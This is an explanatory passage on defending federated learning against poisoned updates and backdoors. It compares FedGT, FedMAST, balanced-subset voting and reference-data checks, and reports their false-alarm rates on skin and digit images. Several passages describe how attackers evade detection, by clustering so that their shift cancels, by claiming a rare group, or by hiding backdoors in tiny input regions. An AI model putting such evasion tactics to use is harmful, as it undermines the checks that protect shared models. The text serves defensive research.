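### FedGT on skin images

FedGT's group tests worked well when clients had similar data. Xhemrishi and colleagues also tried them on ISIC2019, a dataset of skin images from six imaging systems. They divided the images by system and then split the largest parts until they had 15 clients. The clients' images differed in number, in the conditions they showed and in how they looked, and two clients were especially unusual. The attackers labelled melanoma, a skin cancer, as moles.

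The group tests were wrong 19.5% of the time on the skin images, compared with 5.4% and 9.2% on the two datasets with similar clients. Differences between clients' data don't fully explain the higher error, because when attackers instead shifted every label by one, the error on the skin images was only 3.9%, slightly lower than the 4.6% on CIFAR-10.

The choice of measurement may explain part of the difference. In the melanoma attack, the server judged each group only by how many melanomas its model recognised in the small validation set, so a few mistakes could change the result a lot, as with the horses in CIFAR-10. In the label-shifting attack, the server used balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each condition.

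The table shows results for the melanoma attack. Without attackers, every client that FedGT removed was honest.

| Defence on ISIC2019 | Melanomas labelled as moles, no attackers | Balanced accuracy, no attackers | Melanomas labelled as moles, 5 attackers | Balanced accuracy, 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 63.3% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 16.1% | 62.9% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
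| FedGT, threshold | 15.9% | 60.7% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| Removing exactly the attackers | 25.0% | 63.8% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

Xhemrishi and colleagues argue that some of the honest clients had data that harmed the model. Removing those clients would then improve the result, even though it would count as a testing error.

The runs without attackers partly support this. With the threshold version, the share of melanomas that the model mistook for moles fell from 25.9% to 15.9%, which would matter a great deal to patients. But balanced accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.7%, so the model must have got worse at recognising some other conditions. Whether a client counts as harming the model therefore depends on which condition the server checks.

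When the server judged groups by balanced accuracy instead, the threshold version raised that accuracy from 61.9% to 62.7% with no attackers. This gain is too small to be reliable evidence for the argument, because each result without attackers comes from a single run, and training on all 15 honest clients gave 61.9%, 63.3% and 63.8% in different runs. The earlier drop of 2.6 points is only somewhat larger than that spread.

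The argument fails for the threshold version of FedGT when there are five attackers. Removing exactly those five gave a balanced accuracy of 61.0%. The threshold version also removed other clients, and its balanced accuracy was 54.9%. If those other clients had been harmful too, the result should have been higher than 61.0%. Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge that this version removed too many clients. The version that uses the estimated number of attackers removed fewer and scored 61.4%.

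In some runs of the label-shifting attack, the threshold version wrongly expelled clients with more typical data and continued training with the unusual ones. With five attackers, this attack left balanced accuracy at 50.1%, compared with 58.9% when the server removed only the attackers.

The server could wrongly accuse fewer honest clients by giving false accusations more weight than missed attackers when it sets FedGT's threshold. Xhemrishi and colleagues recommend this for heterogeneous data but didn't try it, because they assumed the server knew nothing about the clients in advance.

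### The same few clients

False alarms do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* gives unusually detailed figures on this for FedMAST, which examines individual updates instead of subset models. FedMAST measures features such as an update's length and its angle to the round's average. It normally rejects an update when at least two of three main checks flag it, or when a score accumulated over the client's previous rounds is too high.

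The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. In one set of tests, attackers made their updates resemble honest ones layer by layer, while the clients' data ranged from moderately to very uneven. FedMAST kept the backdoor's success rate at about 2%, but it rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates. The five clients with the most false alarms had 82% to 93% of their updates rejected.

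Bad luck can't explain that concentration. If every honest client had the same 25% chance of rejection and appeared 15 to 20 times, the five with the highest rejection rates would have about half their updates rejected.

More heterogeneous data don't obviously explain the false alarms either. The paper concludes that stronger heterogeneity raises the false-alarm rate, but its detailed figures for the most uneven split imply a rate of about 24%, at the bottom of the range. The five clients rejected most often in that run also had ordinary mixes of labels. On average, each one's most common label made up 43% of its data, compared with 46% across all clients.

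FedMAST's history check can flag honest clients even when there is no attack, because it flags any client whose score is above both the 85th percentile and a fixed minimum. Up to 15% of the clients with enough history can be flagged at any time. But in one test, turning this check off raised false alarms from 23% to 25%, so the other checks must also reject many honest updates.

The rate also depends on the attack. Across six attacks, FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates. The rate was lowest against a backdoor that four attackers had split into parts, possibly because those attackers were easier to distinguish from everyone else.

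Clients whose updates are repeatedly rejected do the same work as everyone else but have much less influence on the model. In the most uneven split, the five clients had 83% of their updates rejected, compared with 19% for other honest clients, so each update they sent was about a fifth as likely to contribute to the model. If such clients were phones whose owners wrote in an uncommon dialect, the shared keyboard might never learn to predict their words well.

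Rejecting a client's updates could also make later rejections more likely. A model that hasn't learned from a client's data will keep receiving large corrections from that client, so the client's next update will look suspicious again. FedMAST leaves out updates without banning the client, but a system that banned clients after five flags would remove one of these five clients after about six appearances. It would remove an honest client with a 19% rejection rate after about 26 appearances.

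No one would notice this from overall accuracy, which fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end of the same run. Checking for false alarms by grouping clients by their labels might also miss it, because these five had ordinary labels. The server would have to record how often it rejects each client and look for honest explanations when it keeps rejecting the same clients.

### Balanced subsets

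A server that knows which clients have similar data can reduce the divergence that honest clients cause by including the same share of each group in every subset. Random subsets differ partly because some include more minority clients than others. If 20% of clients belong to the minority and every subset of 20 includes exactly four of them, the minority moves every model by $0.2v$. This shift cancels when the server compares the models, but the combined model still learns from the minority's data.

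In the earlier example, balancing would reduce the normal level of divergence from 2.6 to 1, so the attack would again raise it by 4.75% rather than 1.8%. Balancing works only for differences the server knows about, and only if enough clients from each group are available.

Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, use balanced groups to improve the kind of voting system that Cao and colleagues developed. Their server doesn't need to know the groups in advance:

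1. Every client starts from the same model, trains on its own data for one pass and sends its update.
2. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers and clusters clients with similar updates.
3. It builds each training group by taking one client from every cluster, so that clients with similar data end up in different groups.
4. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote on every prediction.

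One experiment used 100 clients and images of handwritten digits. Twenty clients had only zeros and ones, another 20 had only twos and threes, and so on. The server formed 20 groups of five clients so that each group had all ten digits. With 50 training images per client, certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients and above 60% with up to nine. Under random grouping, the limits were two and three malicious clients, respectively.

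Balanced groups also gave more consistent results. With four malicious clients, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was about ten percentage points under random grouping, where results depended on how clients were assigned to groups, and about one point under balanced grouping.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the system tolerated up to about twice as many attackers as random grouping did. With some amounts of training data, clustering failed in one trial out of ten and produced 25 groups instead of 20. Even then, certified accuracy was higher than with random groups.

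These datasets are an easy case for clustering, because no two types of client share any labels. Nakada and colleagues didn't test subtler differences, such as those between hospitals that treat the same conditions but use different scanners. Their server also has to read individual updates during clustering, so the method doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

### The catch for detection

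If attackers send similar updates, a server that clusters clients by their updates will put the attackers in one cluster and then spread them evenly across the subsets. Their shift then cancels, just as the honest minority's does.

Suppose five of 100 clients are attackers and the server trains five models on 20 clients each. If the server puts one attacker in each subset, every model moves by $b/20$, so the differences between the models don't reveal the bias. The average poisoning per model is the same as with random subsets.

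The next table compares three ways to assign clients. It uses the same values as before: a 20% honest minority with $\|v\|^2 = 10$, 5% attackers with $\|b\|^2 = 1$, and ordinary variation of 1.

| How the server forms subsets | Normal level of divergence | Average increase from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6 | 1.8% |
| Balanced by known groups, with attackers spread at random | 1 | 4.75% |
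| Balanced by updates, with attackers in their own cluster | 1 | 0% |

The cancellation is complete only if the number of attackers is a multiple of the number of subsets. Otherwise, some subsets have one more attacker than others, and a small signal remains. With 20 subsets and five attackers, 15 subsets would still have no attackers. MMR's main tests used only three models, so three coordinated clients would be enough to put one attacker in each model's subset.

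Nakada and colleagues tested their voting system under unfavourable conditions by placing malicious clients in as many different groups as possible. Ten attackers were then spread across ten of the 20 groups, compared with an average of 8.7 under random grouping. With ten or 11 attackers, the backdoor sometimes succeeded more often than under random grouping, but with eight it succeeded much less often.

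Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also influence which cluster the server puts them in by changing the update they send for clustering. Random assignment based on user IDs, as in *FLCert*, doesn't give attackers that control.

For detection, a server could avoid most of the problem by balancing the subsets on facts it knew before training, such as a hospital's type of scanner or a phone's language, and assigning clients at random within each category. Attackers would then fall into subsets by chance, even if they lied about their category. But nobody may have recorded the differences that matter. In the FedMAST run with the most uneven data, the server couldn't have identified the five clients that FedMAST kept rejecting from their label mix, even if it had known every client's.

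### Comparing similar clients

A server can also compare similar clients with each other instead of spreading them out. A hospital with an old scanner may look abnormal next to 14 other hospitals but ordinary next to three with the same scanner. The results for Multi-Krum suggest that this can help, since the method accepted honest clients with plane photographs only when similar clients were present.

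The server can use this approach for testing without changing which clients train together. Training similar clients together can make voting much worse. When Nakada and colleagues grouped clients by the digits they held, certified accuracy was 27% even with no attackers, compared with 90% for balanced groups. A model trained only on zeros and ones votes for the wrong digit when it is shown a seven.

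Comparing clients within small groups leaves little data for setting a threshold. If the 15 clients in the skin-image test were evenly divided among the six imaging systems, each system would have only two or three clients. As with three subset models, that is too few to estimate normal variation. A client with unique data would have no others to be compared with.

Small groups are also easier for attackers to take over. Five malicious clients are 5% of a population of 100, but if they all claim to have the same rare scanner as four honest hospitals, they become the majority of that scanner's group. A rule based on the group's median would then treat the honest hospitals as outliers.

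A server can also compare each client's updates with that client's earlier ones. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* suggests adjusting FedMAST's checks for individual clients, which might help the five that FedMAST kept rejecting. But an attacker who poisons from the first round would still look normal, and clients that rarely take part would provide too few updates for comparison.

### Trusted reference data

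Examples with known correct answers provide information that the updates can't. If the server had photographs of Southwest planes with correct labels, it could run each client's model on them. A model that recognised the planes would probably come from an honest client, and one that classified them as trucks would be worth investigating. If the server has access only to subset models, it can still check which of them make that mistake.

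Reference data help only if they include the rare cases. If a condition makes up 1% of the data, a random set of 100 items, like FedGT's, has a 37% chance of including no examples of it. At 0.1%, that chance rises to 90%, and the server would need about 3,000 random items for a 95% chance of including at least one example.

A reference set without rare cases can do more harm than having none. A client with mostly rare data may make the model slightly worse on common examples but much better on its own, and a server using that reference set would detect only the decline. Deliberately choosing examples from each known group is therefore more useful than adding random ones, although it can't cover groups nobody has thought of.

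Such data may also be hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues point out that collecting clean data that represent all clients raises privacy concerns, which are often the reason for using federated learning. A suspected client could volunteer a few examples, but an attacker could send correctly labelled examples and train on different ones.

Passing a test on reference data doesn't prove that a model is free of backdoors. Wang and colleagues show that deciding whether a neural network matches a correct reference function on every input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. They also argue that a backdoor can occupy such a small region of the input space that gradient-based methods are very unlikely to find it.

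For example, a model might take 100 numbers between 0 and 1 and have a backdoor that activates only when their average is above 0.75. Fewer than four random inputs in a million would activate it. These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that every realistic backdoor is this hard to find.

### Repeating the same computation

If clients can share their data, the server can stop using unusual updates as evidence of dishonesty. It can instead give the same data to several workers and compare their results, as in Gupta and Vaidya's system. Honest workers will all compute the same update, even from unusual data. For example, if client 5's data really lead to an update of 4.0, two other honest workers will also get 4.0.

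Identifying a single faulty worker takes three copies of each task, which triples the computation. The server can reduce this by repeating only some tasks, chosen at random. If it checks 10% of them, it has an 88% chance of catching a worker within 20 rounds if that worker falsifies every result. The workers mustn't know in advance which tasks it will check.

Honest results also have to match closely, so the server should compare short computations, fix all random choices and allow for small rounding differences.

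This approach suits projects that train on public text using strangers' computers, but not hospitals or phone keyboards, where sharing the data would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

Repeating a computation shows whether a worker followed instructions, but not whether the data were poisoned. If three workers train on the same photographs of planes labelled "truck", they will all return the same poisoned update. But once the data are shared, a person can see that the photographs show planes.
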